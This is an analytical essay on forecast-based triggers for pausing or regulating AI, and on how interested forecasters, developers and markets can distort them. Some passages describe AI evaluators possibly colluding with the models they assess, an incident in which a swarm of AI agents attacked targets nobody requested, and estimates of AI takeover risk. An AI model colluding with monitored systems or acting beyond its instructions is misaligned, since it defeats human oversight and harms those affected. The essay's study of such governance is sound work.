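# Forecast triggers for AI governance, and how to protect them from interested forecasters

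## What a forecast trigger is and where it can be distorted

A forecast trigger is a rule that requires an agreed action when a forecast crosses an agreed threshold, at which point the trigger "fires". People write the rule before the decision is urgent so that nobody has to argue about whether to act when it fires.

Some disaster relief already works this way. The United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) sets money aside for particular countries and hazards and releases it when forecasts reach set thresholds. CERF (2025) reports that storm forecasts for Cuba reached those thresholds on 24 October 2025, and that within four minutes the trigger had fired and released $4 million for food, tents, water tanks and medical supplies. Hurricane Melissa struck the island five days later. The reason to act on a forecast is to gain this lead time, the gap between the trigger firing and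 the harm.

Some people want to govern AI in a similar way, by pausing training, adding safeguards or releasing funds once forecasters put the chance of some dangerous development above a set figure. The alternative is an evidence trigger, which fires only after something is observed, such as a test result or an incident, and may be too late to help.

Forecasters in the two fields have different interests, though. *Anticipatory Action*, from the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA), names a European weather centre as the source of the rainfall forecasts for Guatemala's drought trigger. The centre gains nothing when relief money goes to Guatemala. But the people who know most about advanced AI often work for, own shares in, compete with or campaign against the companies that a pause would stop.

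### Twenty forecasters and a six-month pause

Suppose a government asks twenty forecasters for the chance that AI causes a certain disaster, defined beforehand, within a year if development continues. It takes the plain average of their answers. If the average reaches 10%, developers must pause for six months. The forecasters fall into these groups:

| Number of forecasters | If the pause starts | What they believe |
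|---|---|---|
| 6 | they lose | 6% |
| 4 | they gain | 14% |
| 10 | no stake | 9% |

If everyone is honest the reports add up to 182 percentage points, which makes an average of 9.1%, and the pause does not start.

Ten of the twenty are interested forecasters, meaning they gain or lose from the pause itself, apart from any reward for accuracy. Their stake is the size and direction of that gain or loss. Their honest beliefs already lean the way their interests do. That seems realistic, since someone who thinks AI is very dangerous is less likely to take a job building it. A low forecast from a developer's employee is therefore not in itself a sign of lying.

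A forecast trigger has seven parts: the question, the forecasters, the information they see, the pooling rule that combines their forecasts into one number, the threshold, the action, and the condition for ending the action. An interested party can try to influence any of them, often without anyone making a false forecast.

### The question

Nobody can score forecasts on a question unless it resolves, meaning that someone can later settle it as true or false. The economist Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, lists five things that a question about AI disaster must specify: the course of development it assumes, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the places that count, and the part the AI model must have played. In his example, the question is whether, if OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards,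 a biological incident will kill at least a million people anywhere in the world by June 2029, with access to the model as a necessary or substantial cause.

Whoever drafts those clauses can move the forecast before anyone has made it. Raise the death toll to ten million and honest answers fall.

A trigger can also be distorted when the forecast question is settled. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, a proposed outcome stands unless someone challenges it, and if a challenge goes far enough, the holders of a digital token vote on the answer. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) points out that large token holders can sway these votes. It also describes a case that the market's rules didn't cover, when the 2024 World Blitz chess championship produced two winners but the market allowed for only one.

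*What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) found challenges in only 0.31% of about 529,000 Polymarket contracts, although those contracts held 8.6% of the trading volume. The odds of a challenge were roughly five times higher for contracts with no identifiable source for the answer than for contracts that settle from a mechanical data feed. No data feed will show whether a model was a "substantial contributing factor" in an epidemic, so the 0.31% is probably a poor guide to how likely an AI disaster question is to be challenged.

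The words "if development continues" make the forecast conditional, meaning that it gives the probability of one event given that another happens. Without them the question might have no right answer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows why with a hypothetical Covid-19 example, in which the authorities impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large wave exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A high forecast then prevents the wave and a low forecast allows it, so every forecast is wrong. A pause that starts at 10% creates much the same problem, at least if the pause is effective. The condition avoids this by limiting the question to the case in which development continues, so forecasters don't have to account for the effect of a pause.

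This fix can make the forecasts that trigger a pause impossible to score. The forecasting platform Metaculus collects conditional forecasts in pairs, one for the case where the condition holds and one for the case where it does not. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains that only the forecast whose condition came true receives a score. If the pause starts, the condition that development continues is false, so nobody can score the twenty forecasts that started the pause.

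### The forecasters

The standard way to get honest reports is to pay forecasters by a proper scoring rule. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, defines this as a rule under which a forecaster's expected score is highest when the reported probability equals their true belief.

The Brier score is a simple example. The forecaster's loss is the squared gap between the report and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Take one of the four who believe 14%, and suppose for now that development continues and the question resolves. If she reports 14%, her expected loss is

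0.14 × (1 − 0.14)² + 0.86 × 0.14² = 0.1204.

If she reports 20%, it is

0.14 × (1 − 0.20)² + 0.86 × 0.20² = 0.1240.

If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports *r*, her expected loss is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². She cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when she reports what she believes.

So she does best by reporting honestly, provided she does not care what the government does with her report. But she does care, because she gains from the pause. Adding six points to her report lowers her expected score by 0.0036, and she could easily accept whatever money that loses her if she thinks those points might help push the average over 10%.

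Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives a more everyday example. A mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if the chance of rain is low enough and will otherwise rent a banquet hall, whose owner is related to the town's weather forecaster. An ordinary scoring rule doesn't account for that relationship, so the forecaster may still do better by overstating the chance of rain. Outside interests can bias a forecast in either direction. Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, consider a city deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. A climate scientist with ties to a construction company has reason to overstate the flood risk, while one whose property would lose value beside a barrier has reason to understate it.

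An interested party can also distort the average by influencing who is chosen to forecast. Replacing three of the six forecasters at 6% with three more at 14% raises the average to 10.3%, which starts the pause even though all twenty forecasters reported honestly.

### The information and the pooling rule

AI forecasters depend on developers for much of what they most need to know, such as how an unreleased model performs or what the next training run will involve, whereas weather forecasters use measurements that the recipients of relief do not control. A developer can withhold a bad result or choose when to release it, and the forecasters will then sincerely report a number that is too low. Abaluck expects that some laboratories might hide information in this way to avoid a shutdown.

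The pooling rule comes next. The twenty honest reports have a mean of 9.1%, a median of 9%, and a trimmed mean of 8.9% when the two highest and two lowest reports are dropped. The choice of rule hardly matters here, but it can matter a lot. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) starts with two reports of 30% and 80%. Averaging them gives 55%, while multiplying their odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not) gives 63%. With a threshold of 60%, only multiplying the odds fires the trigger.

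Averaging is the right formula when one of the two sources has read the situation correctly and nobody knows which. If both sources instead started from even odds and then saw independent evidence, multiplying the odds is right, because two independent warnings should cause more alarm than one.

This gives an interested party respectable arguments. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which "extremizing" improved the scores of pooled forecasts in forecasting tournaments. Extremizing means averaging the logarithms of the odds and multiplying the result by a number above one, which pushes the pooled forecast away from 50%. For the twenty forecasters, averaging the log-odds gives 8.7%, and multiplying that average by 1.5 lowers the pooled forecast to 2.9%. A developer could propose the change on grounds of accuracy, cite real evidence for it, and end up with a trigger that is far harder to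 fire.

Prediction markets pool forecasts through trade. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026) describes them as exchanges for contracts whose payout depends on whether a specific event occurs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a "Yes" share pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 9 cents therefore implies a 9% chance. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher has a reason to buy, and buying raises the price.

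A market therefore weighs opinions by the money behind them, whereas the government's average gives each forecaster equal weight. A rich trader with a stake in the pause can spend more to move the price, though other traders can profit by betting against a price they think is wrong. Insiders, who have non-public knowledge of a developer's models or plans, may also have a stake, but they bring information that nobody else has. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people argue limits on insider trading would make prices less informative in markets generally.

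### The threshold

The 10% threshold can be derived from the cost-loss model, a standard tool in weather forecasting. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learned weather prediction, uses the model to judge how valuable a forecast is to different users. Acting costs *C* whether or not the disaster was coming. Failing to act costs *L* if the disaster arrives and nothing if it does not. If the probability of disaster is *p*, the expected cost of doing nothing is *pL*, so acting is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, or *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the six-month pause costs 10 units and would avert a harm of 100, it is worthwhile above 10%. At the honest average of 9.1%, the pause would avert an expected harm of only 9.1 units, so on these numbers the government is right to let development continue.

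The threshold should depend on the harm that the action would avert, which may be less than the harm of the disaster. A pause that only delays half of the danger averts 50 units of harm, so the threshold should be 20%. A forecast of disaster if development continues cannot show how effective the pause would be. Abaluck concedes that the forecasts in his own design indicate that some action is needed, but not which one. A decision market is more ambitious. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes it as a set of conditional markets, one for each possible action, with a rule for choosing among them, such as always taking the action with the best predicted chance of success.

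Since the threshold is a ratio of two estimates, an interested party can move it by disputing the estimates, without mentioning the forecast. If it persuades the government that a pause would cost 15 units, the threshold becomes 15%. Such disputes are hard to settle when the harm is enormous. Abaluck says that a 10% risk of extinction within a year would demand immediate action, but also that even a modest risk might justify a shutdown, and he leaves the choice of thresholds to separate analysis. Guatemala's drought trigger avoids the problem because its threshold is set by how often it should fire, about one year in three. That suits droughts, which are frequent enough to count, but there is no comparable record of AI disasters from which to estimate a rate.

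### The action and how it ends

CERF could release money to Cuba in four minutes because it had agreed on the activities and set the money aside beforehand. A pause on AI development needs at least as much preparation, and interested parties can also weaken it by influencing its wording. If the rule stops only training runs above a certain size, a developer can split a large run into smaller ones or continue research that the rule does not mention, so little changes even when the trigger fires on time.

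Relief money is paid out once, with nothing more to decide until the fund provides more, but a pause needs a rule for ending it. In the twenty-forecaster example, the pause ends after six months. This leaves no later forecast to distort, but the pause ends even if the danger hasn't passed. Under Abaluck's proposal, work resumes once the predicted chance of disaster, given resumption, has fallen for a fixed period. This ties the length of the pause to the risk, but it also gives interested forecasters a second forecast to distort, while losses from the pause grow every week.

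## Proposals to let forecasts trigger AI pauses, safeguards or spending

Abaluck's June 2026 proposal is probably the most detailed design for an AI forecast trigger so far. Another 2026 plan would cap a developer's risk, as estimated by outside assessors, and a third would pay for better forecasts without requiring anyone to act on them. The European Union already expects AI developers to forecast their own progress, but no forecast level automatically triggers a response.

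### Abaluck's AI evaluators

Abaluck wants a government agency or its contractor to use several AI models, which he calls evaluators, as forecasters. They could read, but not change, the code, training runs and research notes of all frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI. Each evaluator would separately forecast the chance of specific dangerous events 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, assuming that a laboratory's current and planned research continues. His examples are a biological disaster and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. The regulator would follow the forecasts on a dashboard.

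He has practical reasons for using machines. They can revise a forecast whenever a laboratory's research changes and answer questions too obscure to attract traders on a prediction market. They are also cheap. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked a commercial AI forecaster how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost him $8. Human superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, would have needed weeks and charged thousands of dollars.

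An AI evaluator could favour someone with a stake, even though it owns no shares and draws no salary. Abaluck would build the evaluators on frontier models, which are made by the same companies that a pause would stop. He also worries that an evaluator might collude with the models it is assessing. To reduce these risks, he would use evaluators from several makers, hide their identities from the laboratories, and have regulators intervene harshly if they detect secret communication.

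The evaluators could also expose laboratories' secrets. If Anthropic's model Claude could read all of OpenAI's code, Anthropic might learn how to copy it. Abaluck would therefore run the evaluators on secure computers with no outbound network connection, and release only the probabilities and a sealed explanation for the regulator. Outside forecasters then couldn't check the reasoning behind a forecast used to stop a company's work.

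When the forecast risk is too high, frontier development pauses until the forecasts fall, and people carry out a long safety audit in the meantime. If the dashboard covers several risks, a rule written beforehand combines their forecasts into one headline number, and Abaluck suggests using the highest. With five risks on the dashboard, someone who wants a pause would then have to inflate only one forecast, while a laboratory that wants to avoid a pause would have to keep all five down.

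Disasters are too rare to show whether the evaluators forecast well, so Abaluck would first test them on more common events. These questions would be as precise as his disaster questions and have the same five parts. The evaluators would have to beat public forecasts of, for example, when a company will release its next model and how well an unreleased model will score on a benchmark. They would also have to predict steps on the way to a disaster, such as how much one AI model can speed up the training of another. Abaluck cites an Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos Preview made a small training program about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. Until the evaluators match superforecasters, he would have superforecasters make forecasts too, though less often.

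Passing these tests would be only partly reassuring. An evaluator could predict release dates very well and still be unable to tell a 1% chance of an epidemic from a 5% chance. Laboratories also choose their own release dates, so a company that wanted to discredit the evaluators could change one.

The biggest gap in the design is that it sets no threshold for a pause, so nobody can say whether the trigger would fire every month or never. It includes a method for combining different risks, but no rule for pooling several evaluators' forecasts of the same risk. It also does not specify how long forecasts must stay low before work resumes, whether a high forecast for one laboratory would also stop its rivals, or whether any official could override the pause.

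### How accurate AI forecasters are

Abaluck's evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting accuracy run by the Forecasting Research Institute. He found that the best AI models of 2025–26 had better Brier scores than the best of July 2024. The newer models did about as well as the median member of the public, but not as well as superforecasters. People had answered the test's questions only once, in July 2024, so he used two AI models to put the two periods on one scale. He could do this because GPT-4.1 scored a steady 0.015 better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the six rounds that included both.

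His conclusion was out of date within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy the institute could not statistically distinguish from that of superforecasters. The institute's earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave the best model a score of 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

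Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human score dates from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in this argument, but the objection is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says its method of comparing newer AI systems with the 2024 human score becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

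Metaculus avoids the problem by giving people and machines the same questions at the same time. Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that Metaculus's team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August AI agents also held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, an open tournament.

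Wilson also found that a team of all 274 AI forecasters finished about 12 points behind the professionals, far worse than the best ten. Abaluck wants evaluators from several makers to protect against collusion, but if some of those makers' models forecast poorly, including them will make the evaluations somewhat less accurate.

The best AI forecasters are now roughly as good as the best people on ordinary questions, but a trigger would rely on conditional questions, which are harder. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought AI had improved since then but was still behind superforecasters.

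Forecasters also tend to underestimate AI itself. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a few famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. By November it had solved one. Some experts doubt that such misses form a pattern. If forecasters do consistently underestimate AI, a forecast trigger will tend to fire late and give less warning. Evaluators with inside access might do better, since they would see results months before the public, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

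Another difficulty is that ForecastBench takes many of its questions from prediction markets and gives forecasters the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the benchmark's forecasters would have done better by copying that price, and that none had reliably beaten it. A question about an AI-caused epidemic is unlikely to have a well-traded price to copy.

The Brier score is also a poor guide to the errors that matter most for a trigger. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 10% and an evaluator reports 1%. That error worsens its expected score by (0.10 − 0.01)² = 0.0081. Even if it made an error that large on every question, its average score would worsen by only about half as much as AI models were improving each year on ForecastBench. But if the threshold were 5%, the error would stop the trigger from firing. A regulator would need to test evaluators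 specifically on many unlikely events.

Alexander's experience suggests how people might treat an unwelcome forecast. He asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which people in his movement are spending heavily to achieve. The forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. He decided the question was probably too unusual for the forecasters and did not change his mind. He may well be right, but a laboratory facing a pause could make the same argument and spend much more money promoting it.

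### The AI Futures Project's cap on risk

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development, which broadly means controlling its speed. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published that August, offers four ways to do this within the United States.

Three proposals would not need a forecast to trigger them. The simplest is a temporary pause. A second would limit how much computing power companies can devote to making AI more capable, for example by requiring them to use 70% of it to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. The government would adjust the percentages as it measured how capable the models were. A third would let companies use only older models, perhaps at least nine months old, to help with AI research.

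The fourth does. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access to each company as an employee has. Each assessor would estimate the existential risk from the company's operations over a coming period, chiefly the risk that humanity permanently loses control to AI. A weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company, would have to stay under a cap. This forecast trigger is more complete than Abaluck's in having a pooling rule and an example threshold, but it is less specific about what a company must do. A company near the cap can use slower but safer methods, monitor its models more closely or withdraw one that misbehaves, and it need not stop work if those measures bring the estimate down.

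The example threshold is 1% per company per month. For comparison, the AI Futures Project points out that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The 1% comes from some openly rough guesses. At full speed, companies might need 18 months to get from AI that automates all of their coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might cut that chance to about 40% without letting China overtake. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one takeover is

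1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%.

But pacing is supposed to make this period longer. If it lasted 30 months, the same monthly cap would allow a total risk of 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. A monthly cap doesn't limit the total unless someone also limits the number of months or tightens the cap as they pass. The group would set the monthly maximum above 1% because it expects the early months to be safer than the later ones. That higher maximum makes it more important to track the total.

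The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly the "Automated Coder" level, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for reaching that level range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing would already be worthwhile, but all want to try a moderate version immediately. They consider waiting dangerous partly because AI may already have passed more dangerous levels by the time everyone agrees it has reached this one.

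They think the risk cap would be the best of the four options if the government ran it well, but also the easiest to corrupt. Companies will press the assessors to find their AI safe, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it dislikes. Because each estimate depends on judgment, nobody could prove that it was biased. Limits on computing power are cruder, but violations are easier to detect.

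Other groups propose thresholds that forecasts would not trigger. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposed in August 2026 that the government specify which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous, and encourage companies to move staff and computing power elsewhere once they exceed a threshold. Like Abaluck, it leaves the thresholds to later analysis. It also points out that people often disagree about pacing because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, so a sceptic may accept a strict rule that applies only at a speed they think AI will never reach.

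In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) are warier of forecasts. They would use them to decide which situations to plan for, but would tie triggers to observable events, such as an AI system completing a software project that takes several weeks.

### Markets that inform decisions

In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) propose that AI companies, other large technology firms and charitable donors sponsor prediction markets. Sponsors would pay some traders to post offers close to the current price, making it easier for others to trade, and those traders would risk their own money on the outcome. The contracts would cover employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead, as well as measures of AI capability. A student could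 check the prices before choosing a career, and a government before designing a retraining programme, but neither would have to act when a price crossed a particular level.

Their standards for a good contract would rule out much of what an AI disaster trigger needs. They want outcomes that anyone can check, and they reject questions about whether AI "caused" something. Abaluck's epidemic question depends on whether AI caused the outcome. They also avoid figures that one company publishes voluntarily, and prefer quantities too large for a trader to manipulate, such as official employment figures for a major occupation.

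A government could fairly easily turn such a market into a spending trigger by promising to release retraining money once the price implied a 50% chance that employment in some occupation would fall by a fifth, though Fradkin and colleagues do not suggest this. In a funding request on Manifund, a site where donors support charitable projects, Fradkin and the economist Ezra Karger ask for $250,000 to spend four months designing contracts and estimating how much subsidy the markets would need. They think the full scheme would cost about $10 million. The $250,000 would not depend on a forecast, since donors' pledges take effect only if the project reaches its minimum goal and wins approval.

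Alexander hopes that AI safety funders will use AI forecasters when making grants, once the forecasters are better at predicting AI. Funders would still use their own judgment on each grant. Unlike CERF's plan for storms, none of these plans commits anyone to release money when a forecast reaches a set probability.

### Forecasting duties for developers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models who sign the Code divide serious risks into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts that several developers make together.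 Developers must explain their assumptions and give the AI Office, which oversees these rules, an unredacted copy of the framework containing the estimate.

That estimate doesn't automatically trigger any action. A developer could report a 90% chance of reaching the next tier within three months and carry on as before. But it must describe in advance the safeguards each tier would need, so it and the AI Office can at least use the forecast to estimate how long the developer has to get them ready.

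Another clause, closer to a forecast trigger, requires developers to act if they find a model's risks unacceptable or can reasonably foresee that they soon will. Before going further, they must take measures to make the risks acceptable, which can mean holding back or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again. But the developer is the forecaster with the largest stake, and it controls almost every part of the trigger. It sets the standard for acceptable risk, makes the forecast and decides whether its own model passes.

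Developers have made little visible use of the option to forecast together. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) summarises a July 2026 meeting between the AI Office and companies that had signed the Code. The safety discussion covered how to monitor models after release and when a developer may take more risk because a competitor already has. CADE mentions no joint forecast. The evaluation group METR (2025) wrote a template to help companies draft frameworks under the Code. It places "Estimated timelines to higher tiers" with risk assessment, separately from the safeguards.

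According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven companies have adopted their own safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first in 2023. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, a forecast can trigger the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will treat this threshold as crossed if it determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will do the same if it observes "or expects" AI progress at double the normal rate, provided that automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely.

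Doubling is a demanding standard. If AI would normally improve ninefold in a year by Anthropic's measure, which combines computing power with efficiency, it would have to improve 81-fold instead, as much as in two normal years. Anthropic doesn't say how probable this must be before it would "expect" it, and it makes the judgment itself. Its plans for when it does expect doubling include ambitious security research, detailed monitoring of its own AI development and published risk reports that outsiders review. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

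### A ban that lasts until experts agree

Expert opinion can also determine when a restriction ends. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. The statement gives no threshold for consensus or method of measuring it.

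The ban would shift the burden of persuasion to the companies. Under Abaluck's trigger, they can carry on as long as the forecasts stay low, so people who want a pause have to get the forecasts raised. Under the ban, the companies would have to win over most of the experts, while their opponents would only need to keep the experts divided.

| Proposal or rule | Who forecasts | What they forecast | What fires | Who can stop it |
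|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abaluck | AI evaluators with access to laboratories' files | Chance of specific disasters if development continues | A pause, at a threshold he leaves open | He names nobody; the pause ends when forecasts stay low |
| AI Futures Project, fourth option | Outside assessors with employee-level access | Each company's existential risk over a coming period | A duty to bring the risk under a cap, for example 1% a month | The government, which can relax the cap |
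| Fradkin and colleagues | Traders in sponsored markets | Jobs, wages and AI capabilities | Nothing | Nobody needs to |
| European Commission, estimated dates | The developer, perhaps with other developers | When its models will pass the next risk tier | Nothing automatic | Nobody needs to |
| European Commission, foreseeable risk | The developer | Whether a model's risk will soon be unacceptable | Safeguards, restrictions or withdrawal, then a new assessment | The developer, by judging the risk acceptable |
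| Anthropic | Anthropic | Whether AI progress will double because of automation | Security research, monitoring and reports that outsiders review | Anthropic, which decides whether it has crossed the threshold |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Scientists, with no panel or method named | Whether developers can build superintelligence safely | The end of a ban, if the public also supports it | Experts who disagree, or the public |

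## Who has an interest in an AI forecast

A useful test of whether a forecaster has an interest in a forecast is whether they would be better or worse off if the trigger fired, regardless of whether the forecast is correct. Caring about the result is too broad a test, because everybody gains if a pause prevents a disaster.

An employee who owns $1 million of a developer's shares would lose $200,000 if a pause cut the shares' value by a fifth, whether or not the danger was real. If it was real, she would also benefit from not dying, but everyone else would share that benefit, so her stake is the $200,000.

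That is a lot compared with what forecasters usually earn. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) paid experts $100 an hour for at most ten hours, plus a chance of a $500 prize for a good explanation. The employee would gain by giving up a $1,000 fee if doing so lowered the chance of a pause by more than half a percentage point.

### Money, career, reputation and conviction

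Financial interests are the easiest to check, because a regulator can ask forecasters to list their salaries, shares, grants and fees, and can put a figure on most of them. Career interests are harder to check, because a forecaster may own no shares and name all her past employers, yet not want to name the company she hopes to join. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises this problem about the outside evaluators whom Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to place inside AI companies. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and expects that evaluators earning a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for one.

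A forecaster also has a reputation to protect, which gives her a reason to repeat her past public statements. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI do what people intend. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. If he later lowered his estimate to 2%, he might find it awkward to tell a government so. A regulator can look up old statements, but cannot easily tell whether a forecaster who repeats them still believes them.

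Conviction is the hardest to classify. Someone who wants a pause only because she thinks disaster is likely has no stake under the test. Someone who wants to stop AI because it takes artists' jobs would want the pause even with no risk of disaster, so she has a reason to inflate the forecast. One way to tell them apart is to ask how low the risk would have to be before they opposed a pause.

Karger and colleagues similarly separated beliefs from preferences by asking people both what six economic policies would achieve and whether they supported them. Economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise labour force participation more than any of the other five policies, but only 13.7% of them supported it. So people can give a favourable forecast for a policy they dislike, at least when their answer has no consequences.

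### How the action changes who gains

The same person can gain from one action and lose from another, or change sides when the details change.

| Party | If all frontier training pauses | What could reverse the interest |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Loses growth | The pause protects its lead |
| Developer that is behind | Loses its chance to catch up | The pause stops only the leader |
| Staff with equity, and investors | Lose if the shares fall | They expect a protected lead to be worth more |
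| Chip suppliers | Lose orders for training | Developers buy more chips to serve customers |
| Evaluators who depend on developers for work | Gain audits to carry out | An angry developer drops them |
| Safety organisations and their funders | Gain influence | The pause draws money away from their own projects |
| Advocates of regulation | Gain a victory | The pause looks like a false alarm |
| Opponents of regulation | Lose, at least for now | The pause looks like a false alarm |
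| Governments | Lose growth, and perhaps a lead over China | They gain power over companies they dislike |
| Traders | Lose if they own AI shares | They have bet that the shares will fall |

Certification would probably suit the biggest developers better than a pause. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and technical staff to get through a complex certification process, which startups and open-source developers would find much harder. A big developer might therefore want a high forecast if the trigger imposed certification, but a low one if it imposed a pause.

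Company leaders also disagree about what the danger is, and each fears something that would hurt his own business. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta fear that a few gatekeepers will control AI, while Anthropic's Amodei fears that powerful capabilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. Nvidia benefits from having many customers, Meta has given away many of its models, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

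An advocate of regulation may not want the trigger to fire yet. If she expects the danger in 2029 and the trigger fires in 2027, the pause may end without a visible benefit, and her opponents will cite it whenever anyone proposes another. Even a pause that prevented a disaster could look like a false alarm, because no disaster would have happened.

Traders can even push a price against their own interest. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* notes that risk-averse traders who use a market as insurance can bias its price. Someone who owns a lot of Nvidia stock might buy contracts that pay out if AI causes a disaster, since the stock would presumably fall in one. Her buying raises the forecast, which makes a pause she doesn't want more likely.

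### The dispute over Amodei's motives

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for AI companies to slow down. Amodei was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to only one step on its own, which was to let in outside evaluators.

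Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* had already described two accusations that such proposals attract. One is that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance. The other is that frightening scenarios are a form of marketing.

A company that wants strict rules gains when the trigger fires, but a company that wants publicity gains from the high forecast itself, even if no government ever acts. The test covers only the first kind of interest. A binding trigger would make this kind of marketing risky, because a company that convinced forecasters its models were dangerous might have to stop training them.

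A slowdown would arguably serve Anthropic. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the company's earlier call for the option of a pause, in June, came days after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. A recent funding round had valued it at close to $1 trillion. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine, but says that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that he isn't worried enough to delay the share sale. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, a leading company could welcome the slowdown even if there were no danger.

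Other evidence is harder to explain by self-interest alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, is often critical of the company but credits it with good decisions that greatly disadvantaged it. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's plan. That would be odd if the plan helped only Anthropic, though it might help all three companies against smaller ones. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among the employers of the signatories of the July letter about pacing, many of whom presumably own shares. Hubinger gave his forecast while defending a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had publicly accused two AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

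Amodei has also faced the opposite complaint. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises an earlier plan of his, which began with transparency laws, as much too weak if powerful AI was only one or two years away. If he had invented the danger to get strict rules, he would presumably have asked for them. A less charitable reading is that he didn't fully believe his own forecast.

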